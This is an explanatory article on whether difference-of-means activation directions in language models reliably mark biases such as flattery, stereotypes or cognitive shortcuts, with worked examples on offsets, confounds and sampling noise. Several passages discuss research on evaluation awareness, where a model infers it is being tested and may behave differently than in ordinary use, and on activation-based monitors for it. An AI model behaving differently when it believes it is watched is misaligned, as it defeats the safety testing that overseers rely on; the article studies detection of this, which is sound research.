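# Does the direction of a mean activation over a set of prompts reliably mark a systematic bias in a language model?

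## What is a mean activation over a set of prompts, and what would make it evidence of a bias?

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. As it processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A mean activation is the average of these lists over a set of prompts that share some property, such as prompts in which the user seeks praise. Researchers often subtract the average over a second set that lacks the property, and treat the difference as a direction. If the activation for a new prompt lies far along that direction, they may take this as a sign that the model is inclined to flatter. The same method has produced directions for stereotypes, errors of judgement, falsehood and a model's awareness that it is being tested.

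Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, hope to detect a bias-prone state before it affects the answer, and to suppress the bias without retraining by subtracting its direction while the model runs. An internal marker might also help auditors. Safety testing relies on the assumption that behaviour under test is informative about behaviour in ordinary use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, point out that this assumption can fail if a model infers that it is being evaluated. An auditor who has only the transcripts may not notice. Using a marker would require access to the activations, which makers of closed commercial models generally do not give.

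The difficulty is that an average keeps everything its prompts had in common, and prompts that share one property usually share others.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, these vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe each layer as two blocks. An attention block moves information from one token position to another, and a small neural network then works on each position separately. Both blocks add their output to a running total at each position, the residual stream. For the token at position $i$ in a text $x$, the total after layer $\ell$ is

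$$h_\ell^i(x)=e^i(x)+\sum_{k=1}^{\ell}o_k^i(x)$$

where $e^i$ is the vector from the initial look-up and $o_k^i$ is what layer $k$ adds. This total is the activation at that layer and position. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 96 layers, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens yields 96,000 activations, each with thousands of entries. A "mean activation" is therefore undefined until someone names a layer and a position.

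Elhage and colleagues also note that rotating the whole residual stream, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A single entry in the list therefore need not mean anything, which is one reason researchers look for directions. The linear representation hypothesis, that a human concept occupies one direction, is a separate empirical assumption that the architecture does not guarantee.

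According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide in the documentation of the company's software library, a chat model still receives a conversation as a sequence of tokens. A chat template turns the messages into that sequence and inserts control tokens that show who is speaking. These tokens can differ even between models with the same base, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which both descend from Mistral-7B. Many templates also end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the last token of the prompt is part of the template and is identical for every prompt in the study.

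This matters because most studies record the activation at the last token, as *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) notes, though some use the last several. The choice has a rationale. Attention has by then had the chance to gather information from the whole prompt, and the model computes the start of its reply at that position. The alternative is to average over all $T$ tokens of the prompt:

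$$\bar h_\ell(x)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}h_\ell^i(x)$$

An average over all tokens depends less on a single template token, but it includes every greeting, instruction and punctuation mark, and prompt length can affect it in another way.

### From prompts to a direction

The usual recipe has six steps: choose the prompts, record the activations, average them within each prompt set, subtract one average from the other, scale the result to length one, and project new prompts onto it. With the layer and position fixed, $h(x)$ can stand for the activation of prompt $x$. The mean activation of a prompt set $A$ with $n$ prompts is

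$$\mu_A=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x\in A}h(x)$$

Suppose a model had activations with only two entries. Set $A$ holds two questions in which the user announces an answer, with activations (12, 6) and (14, 4). Set $B$ holds the same questions without the user's answer, with activations (9, 2) and (11, 0). The mean activations are $\mu_A$ = (13, 5) and $\mu_B$ = (10, 1). The difference of means is

$$d=\mu_A-\mu_B=(3,4)$$

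and its length is $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$. Dividing by that length gives the reference direction:

$$r=\frac{d}{\lVert d\rVert}=(0.6,\,0.8)$$

The projection of a new prompt is the dot product of its activation with $r$. For an activation of (12, 3):

$$p(x)=h(x)\cdot r=12\times 0.6+3\times 0.8=9.6$$

A projection of 9.6 is hard to interpret without the projections of the two means, which are 11.8 for $A$ and 6.8 for $B$. Along this direction, the new prompt therefore lies slightly more than halfway from $B$ to $A$. A prompt with the activation (16, 0) would also project to 9.6, despite being far from (12, 3), because a projection ignores differences at right angles to the direction. Researchers usually compare average projections between two prompt sets, two moments of a conversation or two versions of a model, and a change in that average is called a shift.

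Some studies skip the subtraction and use one mean activation, scaled to length one, as the reference. In the example, the directions of $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are only about 15 degrees apart, even though the prompt sets differ in the property under study. Most of each mean is an offset that nearly all prompts share whatever their content, and this offset can be large in real models.

Heidari and colleagues apply the full procedure to evaluation awareness. They use 16 pairs of prompts, where one prompt in each pair contains "You are talking to a real user:" and the other contains "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". They record the last-token activation at each layer, average the 16 differences within pairs, scale the result to length one and project the activations of other prompts onto it. Averaging the differences gives the same vector as subtracting the two averages, but pairing controls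 for content, since two prompts that are otherwise identical cannot differ in topic.

The researcher also decides which way the direction points. In Heidari and colleagues' version, prompts that resemble ordinary use have high projections and prompts that resemble a test have low ones. *Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation* (2025) subtracts the mean for biased examples from the mean for neutral ones, so a positive shift points away from bias. *Investigating Bias Representations in Llama 2 Chat via Activation Steering* (2024) uses the opposite order, stereotype minus anti-stereotype.

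A direction can also be applied to prompts that differ in format from the ones used to compute it. *Latent Fact-Checking* (2026) computes its direction from true and false claims inside an annotation template, then uses it to classify claims without the template. This works only to the extent that the direction represents the same thing in both formats.

### Three meanings of "bias"

In machine learning the word often means nothing more than a constant. The textbook chapter *Linear Regression* predicts a house price as a weighted sum of floor area and age plus a number $b$, the bias or intercept, which is the same for every house. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, carry this usage over to activations. They write each activation as

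$$x_i=\alpha_i f+b+v_i$$

where $f$ is the direction of a behaviour, $\alpha_i$ its strength in that activation, $v_i$ whatever is peculiar to that activation, and $b$ the "bias vector" common to all of them. If the $v_i$ are independent and centred on zero, they cancel in a large average, which leaves $\alpha f+b$, with $\alpha$ the average strength. This $b$ is the shared offset. It is not a setting that one can look up inside the model: Jorgensen and colleagues estimate it by averaging activations over a sample of training text.

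A systematic bias is a lean in a model's outputs that persists when features of the prompt that should not matter change. Huang and colleagues define the cognitive biases they study as "systematic, reproducible deviations from correct answers", which requires tasks with a computable right answer. One of their examples is a model that prefers whichever of two products is listed first. To test for this, one can swap the order and see whether the model still prefers the product listed first. For flattery, where there may be no right answer, one can reverse the user's stated opinion and see whether the model's verdict reverses too.

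In everyday use, "bias" means prejudice about social groups. A prejudice that shows up reliably in a model's outputs is also a systematic bias, and Huang and colleagues count social bias as one of four families of bias. Other systematic biases, such as a preference for the first item in a list, involve no social group.

The shared offset is easy to mistake for either of these because it is present whatever the prompt is about, hardly varies, and comes from the model rather than the user. An ingrained prejudice could have the same properties. But averaging activations over prompts about immigrants gives much the same strong direction as averaging over prompts about bridges, so finding that direction doesn't show that the model is prejudiced against immigrants, even if it is called the model's "bias vector" elsewhere. The $b$ in the house-price formula is a similar offset, and deleting it would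 make the estimates worse without making any of them fairer.

The literature does not always distinguish between the meanings of "bias". In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) subtract the mean over their full dataset to reduce "the influence of general model biases". The subtraction certainly removes a constant, but whether it removes a lean or a prejudice depends on whether one was equally present throughout the dataset.

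A constant offset in a model's activations can cause a bias. Elhage and colleagues observe that in simple transformers with only attention blocks, constant terms mostly add fixed amounts to the output scores. Such a term would make certain tokens more likely on every prompt. But this has to be established from the outputs, not from the size of the offset.

### Four claims that need separate evidence

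"This direction marks a bias" combines four claims, and a study can support one of them while leaving the others open.

The direction should be stable, meaning that a fresh sample of the same kind of prompts gives nearly the same direction. The common measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two directions of length one, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Stability is necessary but easy to achieve. Averaging cancels accidental differences between prompts, just as it cancels the $v_i$ in Jorgensen and colleagues' formula, but it keeps everything the prompts share. A direction can therefore be almost perfectly reproducible and reflect only the prompts' template.

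**The direction responds to the named property and not to other features that vary with it.** *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) states that a difference of means approximately isolates the target when the other components have similar means in both groups. If every prompt in the control set opens with an instruction to think carefully and no prompt in the other set does, the difference reflects the presence of the instruction as well as the bias. Huang and colleagues therefore put an instruction with the same structure in both sets and vary only whether it encourages or discourages the mental shortcut in question. Differences that come from layout, template or wording are format artefacts, and differences that come from the number of tokens are length artefacts. To rule them out, a researcher has to vary the property and each of these features separately, holding one fixed while changing the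 other.

**The direction should correlate with biased behaviour.** A systematic bias is a property of a model's output, but the labels on prompt sets describe its input. A model that reliably rejects stereotypes must still represent the difference between a stereotyped sentence and a neutral one, so even a fair model can have a direction that separates the two. The same limit applies to a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations. Evidence about behaviour has to come from the text the model produces. Heidari and colleagues have a second language model score each answer from 0 to 3 for signs that the first model recognises a test, then compare this score with the projection onto the direction, prompt by prompt. Comparing only averages would be weaker evidence, because one prompt set can average higher on both measures even if the prompts with the highest projections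 are not the ones with biased answers.

**Changing it changes that behaviour specifically.** The usual test is steering, which adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs:

$$h\leftarrow h+\alpha r$$

Evidence that a direction causes a bias has to show an effect specific to that bias, because a large enough push in any direction disturbs a model, and a disturbed model may give fewer biased answers simply because its answers are worse. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses random vectors of matching length as a control. A convincing result would show a larger effect than those vectors produce and little change in behaviour unrelated to the bias. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) treats detecting a condition and controlling behaviour as separate questions. A monitor can detect a bias even if the direction doesn't cause it, but a correction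 that subtracts the direction depends on that causal link.

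## Why do unrelated prompts share a mean direction?

In most language models, activations cluster in a region some distance from zero, so any two of them lie in roughly the same direction from zero. Researchers call this property anisotropy. This is why a mean over prompts about immigrants can nearly coincide with a mean over prompts about bridges.

The usual test averages the cosine similarity between the activations of random pairs of unrelated inputs. If activations were spread evenly around zero, this average would be close to 0. Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, ran the test on computer programs in three code models. The average was at least 0.74 at every layer and reached as high as 0.98. For unrelated questions in ordinary language, *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports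 averages above 0.90 in several of Alibaba's Qwen models.

A second measure divides the length of the mean activation by the average length of the individual activations:

$$R=\frac{\left\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} h(x_i)\right\rVert}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\lVert h(x_i)\rVert}$$

A value near 1 means the activations mostly point in one shared direction. If all activations had the same length, $R^2$ would equal the average cosine. Diera and colleagues found values from 0.85 to 0.99. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) reports 0.95 for Mistral-7B on prompts describing 169 demographic groups, which corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.90. Those prompts differed only in the words naming the group, so part of what they shared was their template.

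*Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) traces this observation to Mu and Viswanath, who found in 2018 that word vectors had a common mean and a few dominant directions that reflected word frequency more than meaning. Removing the mean and those directions made the vectors more useful. In language models, Jorgensen and colleagues found substantial anisotropy in GPT-2, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX but much less in Llama 2, so researchers have to measure it in the model they are studying.

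### Averaging keeps the offset

Averaging over more prompts does not shrink the offset $b$. In Jorgensen and colleagues' decomposition, the mean of a large set of activations converges to $\alpha f+b$, where $\alpha f$ is the behaviour's part. The average of the $n$ independent remainders $v_i$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a hundred times as many activations make it about ten times smaller. If $b$ is much longer than $\alpha f$, the mean points mostly along $b$.

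Their remedy, mean-centring, is to estimate $b$ as the average activation over general text and subtract it. They tested this in 2023 on GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, using 200 short stories each from fantasy, science fiction and sport. For each genre, they averaged the activations at layer 29 and found the vocabulary items furthest along the direction of that average. Without centring, the top five were the same for every genre: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". With centring, the fantasy list began with "enchanted" and "mystical", the science fiction list included "interstellar", and the sports list included "victorious" and "triumph".

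In another experiment, they averaged the activations of GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, over prompts demonstrating a task, such as naming a country's capital. They then added this average to the model's activations as it handled a new case without examples. At layer 15, accuracy over six tasks was 29.2% with the raw average and 45.7% with the centred one. Most of the gain came from two tasks, naming capitals and translating English into French. Centring did not help at every layer, and it did not reliably help most at the layers with the strongest anisotropy. The offset clearly interfered, but these results do not establish that removing it left only the behaviour.

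### How large the offset is, and where it comes from

More recently, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, averaged the activations of each of the 1,000 most frequent tokens in a collection of web text over its occurrences, and then averaged those 1,000 means. The length of this overall mean is the size of the offset, and the average distance of a token's mean from it measures how much tokens differ.

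| Model and layer | Length of the overall mean | Average distance from it | Distance ÷ length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 0 (input) | 2.4 | 2.7 | 1.12 |
| GPT-2, layer 1 | 34.8 | 26.6 | 0.76 |
| GPT-2, layer 6 | 54.1 | 44.1 | 0.81 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 (last) | 379.1 | 114.8 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 0 (input) | 25.5 | 78.3 | 3.07 |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 13 | 94.5 | 65.5 | 0.69 |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 26 (last) | 424.3 | 280.6 | 0.66 |

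Suppose two tokens' means differ from the overall mean in directions perpendicular to it and to each other. The cosine between the two means is then $1/(1+q^2)$, where $q$ is the ratio in the last column. This gives about 0.92 at the last layer of GPT-2 and 0.70 at the last layer of Gemma-2, but only 0.10 at Gemma-2's input. Means over whole prompt sets will often have an even higher cosine, because averaging over many different texts cancels more of what is specific to each text.

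In both models the offset is small at the input and grows as the layers add to the residual stream. ojorgensen (2023), in *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, noticed the same pattern in GPT-2 XL and concluded that the initial token vectors cannot fully explain the offset. The post's guess is that the offset may preserve differences in feature strength through layer normalisation, which rescales each activation to a standard length before a layer reads it. Without an offset, a weak and a strong version of the same feature would become identical after rescaling, because they differ only in length. With an offset of length 10, a perpendicular feature of strength 0.5 tilts the activation by about 3 degrees and one of strength 5 by about 27 degrees, and rescaling does not change these angles. The post does not test this idea. If it is right, the offset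 has a function in the model that is unrelated to any opinion or prejudice.

### What centring does to a comparison

Suppose two prompt sets have these mean activations:

$$\mu_1=(10,1,0),\qquad \mu_2=(10,0,1)$$

They share an offset of length 10 and differ by perpendicular parts of length 1. Their dot product is 100 and each has length $\sqrt{101}$, so

$$\cos(\mu_1,\mu_2)=\frac{100}{101}\approx 0.99$$

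The mean activations (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of about 0.99, but subtracting their shared offset (10, 0, 0) leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), whose cosine is 0. If these were the raw means for "flattery" and "stereotype" prompts, a researcher who compared them might conclude that the two biases have a common mechanism, even though the components specific to each are unrelated.

Getting a cosine of 0 requires knowing the offset from a source other than these two prompt sets. If the researcher estimates it from these two sets alone, the centre is (10, 0.5, 0.5), the centred means are (0, 0.5, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5), and their cosine is −1. Subtracting the midpoint of any two distinct means leaves two vectors in exactly opposite directions, so this cosine doesn't show whether the two properties are opposites.

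### A few very large coordinates

Centring does not fix every problem with cosines. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a widespread pattern in which a few coordinates take exceptionally large values. Adler and colleagues counted the coordinates whose typical size exceeded 15 times the median at some layer, and found 10 of 768 in GPT-2 and 53 of 5,120 in Qwen-3-14B. They also cite Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), who found that a single coordinate accounts for about 76% of the expected cosine between two random tokens in GPT-2's final layer.

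These coordinates contribute to the shared offset because they depend little on the input. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that in Qwen3-4B, once a token's activation acquires such values, it keeps nearly the same direction across inputs and tasks. The effect is closely linked to the first token of a text, which is one way prompt length can affect an average over tokens.

Centring removes a perfectly constant coordinate, but one that is only approximately constant can still dominate, because a small percentage of a very large number may exceed everything else. Suppose two differences of means have length 1 and are perpendicular in all the ordinary coordinates, and one further coordinate, with a value of around 300, differs by 1% between the prompt sets in both cases. It adds 3 to each difference, and the cosine between them becomes $9/10=0.9$. With another sample of prompts,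 the same coordinate might add only 0.5 to each, and the cosine would be $0.25/1.25=0.2$. A projection is also a sum of products over coordinates, so a single large coordinate can dominate it in the same way.

Tsatsos (2026) encountered this problem in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* when he measured how far the direction from harmless to harmful requests turned between a base model and successors trained from it. Taking the difference between the two sets of requests had already cancelled the constant offset, but in the family based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the raw cosines between the base and successor directions still ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which overlapping subset of the prompts he used. Tsatsos attributes this instability to a few very large coordinates and declines to interpret the raw cosines.

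He corrects for this by dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model before comparing directions. Using each model's own standard deviations instead changed the cosines by at most 0.013 at the layers he selected. However, Adler and colleagues found that in Gemma-2 the highest-variance coordinates help distinguish tokens, so scaling every coordinate to equal weight removes some information. In GPT-2, equal weights made the differences between tokens clearer.

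### The baseline decides what remains

Mean-centring requires a second collection of text, and anything the two collections do not share survives the subtraction. ojorgensen illustrates this with the sports stories, whose mean one can write as

$$\mu_{\text{sports stories}}=\text{sport}+\text{story}+\text{offset}$$

Subtracting a web-text mean removes the offset but leaves both the sport and story components. At an intermediate layer of GPT-2 XL, the top words for the result included "swirling", "clenched", "pounding" and "longing", which suit dramatic fiction as much as sport. Subtracting the mean over stories of several genres instead gave "applause", "spectators", "scoreboard" and "Wembley". The post presents these lists as anecdotal evidence, but the reasoning also applies to other sets of prompts.

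Chat prompts present the same problem because ordinary web pages do not contain the chat template or the system instruction that often comes with it. If a researcher averages activations over chats in which the user seeks praise and subtracts a web-text mean, the resulting direction still includes the chat format, so chats in which nobody seeks praise may also have high projections onto it. A better baseline would be chats in the same template in which the user does not seek praise, which turns the calculation into a difference between two prompt sets. That baseline is not neutral either. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) points out that a collection meant to represent the absence of a property has its own mean, which need not be zero.

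Diera and colleagues therefore choose a baseline to suit each comparison. They subtract the mean over all code samples when comparing programming languages with one another, and the mean over code and English together when comparing code with English.

The choice of collection matters even among collections of ordinary prose. Adler and colleagues used attention statistics from one collection to predict each token's mean activation in another, after removing the overall mean from both the predictions and the measurements. For GPT-2, statistics from one set of web pages predicted the means in a different set about as well as that set's own statistics did, with an average cosine of 0.91 in both cases. With statistics from books published before 1919, the average cosine on web text was only 0.83. Chat transcripts, with their fixed template, could plausibly differ more from web text than old books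 do.

Centring can also improve a result for the wrong reason. Robbani compared the distances between demographic groups inside Mistral-7B with the distances between the same groups' answers in Pew Research Center surveys. Centring raised the correlation from 0.185 to 0.301 when he pooled all types of group, such as age, party, race and religion, but lowered it within each of the three types he checked. He concluded that the pooled gain came from differences in scale between types and did not adopt centring.

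### A lean that is present on every prompt

A more basic limit concerns biases that never switch off. Suppose a model leans towards flattery by an amount $\alpha_0$ on every text, and individual prompts only add to or subtract from that, so $\alpha_i=\alpha_0+\delta_i$. Its activations are then

$$h(x_i)=\delta_i f+(b+\alpha_0 f)+v_i$$

The shared offset $b+\alpha_0 f$ includes the model's constant bias $\alpha_0 f$, so subtracting the offset also removes the bias. A model with no such bias and a harmless constant offset of $b+\alpha_0 f$ would produce exactly the same activations, so collecting more prompts cannot distinguish the two cases.

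The problem arises gradually. Venhoff and colleagues describe a common shortcut for cases without matched counterexamples: average the examples that show a behaviour and subtract the mean over the full dataset. That dataset includes the examples themselves. If a share $p$ of it shows the behaviour, and $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the means with and without it, then

$$\mu_+-\big[p\,\mu_++(1-p)\,\mu_-\big]=(1-p)(\mu_+-\mu_-)$$

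The direction is right, but its length falls as the behaviour becomes more common. The length drops to half at $p=0.5$, a tenth at $p=0.9$, and zero at $p=1$. Scaling the result to length one hides this shrinkage until sampling noise dominates. The method therefore works best for occasional behaviour and fails for a bias that affects every answer.

If the lean appears only when the model acts as an assistant, subtracting the mean activation over web text would preserve it. But this would also preserve the effect of the chat format, which is present on exactly the same prompts. Subtracting the mean over chat prompts would remove both. Separating them requires looking at the model's output.

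### Prompt-only queries

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind in *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*. They studied older models such as BERT, a Google model that predicts a missing word, using templates for factual questions. In one template, a subject "is affiliated with" a religion, and the model predicts the religion. A prompt-only query replaces the subject with a meaningless symbol. Even without a real subject, BERT gave "Christian" a probability of as much as 90%. When Xu and colleagues used "Albanians" as the subject, BERT again predicted "Christian", though the benchmark's answer is "Muslim".

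They then took the final-layer activation for the full question, subtracted the activation for the prompt-only query, and used the model to convert the result into word scores. Because the conversion after the final layer is essentially linear, this amounts to subtracting one list of word scores from the other. That would not hold at an earlier layer, where the result would still have to pass through nonlinear steps. After the subtraction, BERT's answer for Albanians was "Muslim".

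On a benchmark in which every answer is about equally common, the subtraction raised BERT's accuracy with handwritten templates from 20.0% to 24.2%, and that of Llama 2 7B, a larger and more recent model from Meta, from 27.5% to 31.9%. On a benchmark with uneven answers, accuracy fell from 37.1% to 32.4% for BERT and from 51.9% to 48.4% for Llama 2. Xu and colleagues attribute the fall to fewer lucky guesses. In the uneven benchmark, "jazz" is the right answer to more than 70% of questions about musical genre, so a bias towards a common answer can raise a model's accuracy. When they removed questions whose answers the templates favoured, the subtraction improved BERT's accuracy on this benchmark too, although this filter also removes the questions on which the bias was most likely to help.

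The test shows whether the part that all questions in a template share pushes the output towards a particular answer, which the size of a mean activation cannot show. Xu and colleagues treat equal probabilities as the unbiased ideal, but an uneven guess about an unknown person's religion may just reflect how common each religion is in the relevant population. An answer that stays the same when the subject contradicts it, as with the Albanians, is better evidence of a systematic bias. The push may also come from one wording, so a researcher would need to repeat the query with paraphrases before attributing the push to the model. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that masking the subject may not be the best way to estimate the push.

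A prompt-only query can also miss a prejudice. A model might treat two ethnic groups differently when a prompt names them but give unbiased answers when the prompt names no group. Detecting this prejudice requires prompts that differ in the group they name.

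## What does the difference between two means contain?

Subtracting one mean activation from another removes the shared offset but leaves every average difference between the two prompt sets. Venhoff and colleagues write that the resulting vector captures the direction that "differentiates the two datasets with respect to the target concept". The vector does differentiate the datasets, but whether it does so with respect to the target concept depends on how the researcher chose the prompts.

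### The difference as a sum of features

Assume that a model represents features linearly, where a feature is anything about a prompt that changes its activation, such as its topic, its tone or its layout. Each feature $j$ has a direction $f_j$ of length one and a strength $s_j(x)$ in prompt $x$, which is zero if the prompt lacks the feature. The activation is then

$$h(x)=b+\sum_j s_j(x)\,f_j+v(x)$$

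with the shared offset $b$ and the remainder $v$ as before. Averaging over a prompt set replaces each strength with its average, and the offset drops out of the subtraction:

$$\mu_A-\mu_B=\sum_j\left(\bar s_j^{A}-\bar s_j^{B}\right)f_j+\left(\bar v^{A}-\bar v^{B}\right)$$

In large samples the last bracket shrinks towards zero. The remaining sum multiplies each feature's direction by the difference in its average strength between the two sets. The property the researcher had in mind is one term among many, and the formula gives it no extra weight.

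A feature can contribute a lot to the difference because it is strong or because it is much more common in one set. Even a very strong feature contributes nothing if both sets contain it equally. Many small confounds can also add up. A hundred features that each contribute 0.1 in perpendicular directions sum to a vector of length 1. If the concept also contributes 1, in a direction perpendicular to all of them, the cosine between the difference and the concept is only 0.71.

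The formula assumes that features add. Interactions are consistent with this assumption, because "flattery in a multiple-choice question" can count as a feature of its own, but they make it harder to tell which terms belong to flattery.

According to Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, the difference of means recovers a concept's direction provided that the concept varies independently of everything else in the data used for the estimate. In one experiment, they wanted an image model's direction for the background of a photograph, land or water, so they placed each of 64 birds on both backgrounds. Every bird appears equally often in both sets, so its species, colour and pose cancel.

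Text is harder to edit this cleanly because changing a prompt's meaning also changes its words. In Heidari and colleagues' pairs, every evaluation prompt mentions "an AI evaluator" and none of the other prompts mentions an AI. The difference therefore contains the full effect of mentioning an AI, along with any recognition that the prompt is a test.

Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLexSteer*, treat the choice of prompts as the central problem. They note that the two sets of prompts often differ in length, syntax, shared words, answer format and task framing, so the direction "may encode artifacts rather than the intended concept". They want to push a model from one word towards a related one, such as from "treasury" to "bank". Each prompt asks the model to guess a word from a list of clues. In each pair of prompts, both lists include clues that fit either word, such as "money"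 and "finance", and the other clues fit only one, such as "teller" or "bonds".

Filters remove pairs in which a clue gives the answer away or the lists differ in length by more than two tokens. These and other criteria reduce 500 candidate pairs to about 130 for each pair of words. One criterion is that a probe can use the model's activations to tell the two lists apart. This removes cases in which the difference between the means would be mostly noise, but a formatting quirk that distinguished the lists would pass as easily as a difference in meaning.

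### A concept and a layout

Suppose a concept has strength 1 and appears in 80% of the prompts in set $A$ and 20% of those in set $B$. A multiple-choice layout has strength 3 and appears in 90% of $A$ and 10% of $B$. The two features have perpendicular directions, and everything else is balanced. Writing the concept's coordinate first,

$$\mu_A-\mu_B=\big((0.8-0.2)\times 1,\;(0.9-0.1)\times 3\big)=(0.6,\,2.4)$$

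The length of this vector is about 2.47, so its cosine with the concept is $0.6/2.47\approx 0.24$. Scaling it to length one gives the reference direction $r\approx(0.24,\,0.97)$. This direction lies within 15 degrees of the layout's, though a researcher might call it the concept's direction.

The consequences for individual prompts are worse. Leaving out the shared offset, the projections are:

| Prompt or average | Activation | Projection |
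|---|---|---|
| Concept only | (1, 0) | 0.24 |
| Layout only | (0, 3) | 2.91 |
| Average of set $A$ | (0.8, 2.7) | 2.81 |
| Average of set $B$ | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.34 |

A prompt with only the layout scores twelve times as high as one with only the concept. The layout-only prompt also scores above the average for set $A$, while the concept-only prompt scores below the average for set $B$. Yet the direction separates the two sets well, and it would also separate new prompts from the same sources.

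The factor of twelve arises because a feature's strength counts twice. It determines both how much of the feature enters the direction and how far a new prompt with that feature lies along the direction. For perpendicular features, the projection of a prompt with only one feature is proportional to the imbalance times the strength squared, which is $0.8\times 9=7.2$ for the layout and $0.6\times 1=0.6$ for the concept.

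This makes strong features troublesome even when they are nearly balanced between the two sets. Suppose the concept appears in every prompt of $A$ and none of $B$, and the layout appears in 55% of $A$ and 45% of $B$. The difference is (1, 0.3), whose cosine with the concept is 0.96. Despite this high cosine, a prompt with only the layout scores 90% as high as one with only the concept.

### Sampling error

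A study uses a finite number of prompts, so its difference of means also contains noise. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* derives the size of this noise for a simple case, in which one set is fixed and the other consists of $N$ random samples. As *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) shows, the total variance of the difference is then $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/N$. Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the samples, and its trace, $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$, is the sum of the variances of all the entries in an activation. If both sets are independent random samples, the two contributions add, and the noise has an expected squared length of

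$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_A)}{n_A}+\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_B)}{n_B}$$

If this variation is spread over thousands of dimensions, the noise is nearly perpendicular to the true difference. The cosine between the estimated and true differences is then about $D/\sqrt{D^2+\varepsilon^2}$, where $D$ is the length of the true difference and $\varepsilon$ is the length of the noise. Suppose both traces are 100 and $D=1$. With 50 prompts in each set, $\varepsilon^2=100/50+100/50=4$ and the cosine is about 0.45. With 5,000 in each set, $\varepsilon^2=0.04$ and the cosine is about 0.98.

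A researcher who doesn't know the true difference can still check an estimate of it by repeating the calculation with a fresh sample. The expected cosine between the two estimates is about $D^2/(D^2+\varepsilon^2)$, which is 0.20 with 50 prompts per side and 0.96 with 5,000. The square root of this expected cosine approximates each estimate's cosine with the true difference.

However, "the truth" here means the difference that an unlimited number of similar prompts would give. In the layout example, that difference is (0.6, 2.4), and more prompts only bring the estimate closer to it. With 5,000 prompts and a trace of 100 on each side, two independent estimates would have a cosine of about 0.99 with each other, but each would have a cosine of only 0.24 with the concept.

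The confound also makes the direction look more reliable. With 50 prompts a side and a balanced layout, the true difference would be (0.6, 0), and the cosine between two estimates of it would be about 0.08. With the unbalanced layout, the true difference is four times as long, and the cosine rises to about 0.60. A researcher who compared the designs on stability alone would wrongly choose the unbalanced one.

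Matched pairs reduce the noise because the effect of a topic that both prompts share cancels. The remaining noise depends on how much the within-pair differences vary. Wang and colleagues point out that working pair by pair also lets a researcher inspect each difference.

Heidari and colleagues have only 16 pairs. With 16 unmatched prompts on each side and traces of 100, the estimated difference would have a cosine of about 0.27 with the true difference. If matching reduced the trace to 4 for the within-pair differences, the cosine would be about 0.89. These traces are invented, but they show why a small set of close pairs can be more precise than a larger set of unrelated prompts.

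Heidari and colleagues also test their direction on four datasets that contain none of the 16 pairs, and compare its correlations with those of a random direction. The random direction shows how strong a correlation could arise by chance. But a direction that consistently tracked the mention of an AI could also outperform a random one, so the comparison does not control for that confound.

### What a trained probe estimates

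A difference of means uses only the two averages. A trained probe also takes account of how activations vary within each set. Logistic regression, the most common method, chooses weights that best predict which set a prompt came from. The covariance-corrected difference of means, also known as Fisher's discriminant, has a similar aim and a simple formula:

$$w=\Sigma_W^{-1}(\mu_A-\mu_B)$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the average covariance within the two sets. If the coordinates vary independently, this divides each coordinate of the difference by its variance within the sets. A coordinate that fluctuates a lot for other reasons then receives less weight.

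*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives an example in which two coordinates share a disturbance. The first coordinate is $x_1=s+d$, where $s$ is the signal and $d$ is the disturbance, which is unrelated to the signal. The second is $x_2=d$. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the ideal probe has weights (1, −1). The second coordinate has a large weight even though it contains no signal.

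Now suppose that both $s$ and $d$ average 1 higher in set $A$ than in set $B$. The difference of means is (2, 1), and a projection onto it rises with the disturbance, while a projection onto (1, −1) does not. So (1, −1) is the better detector of the signal, even though increasing the signal moves an activation along (1, 0).

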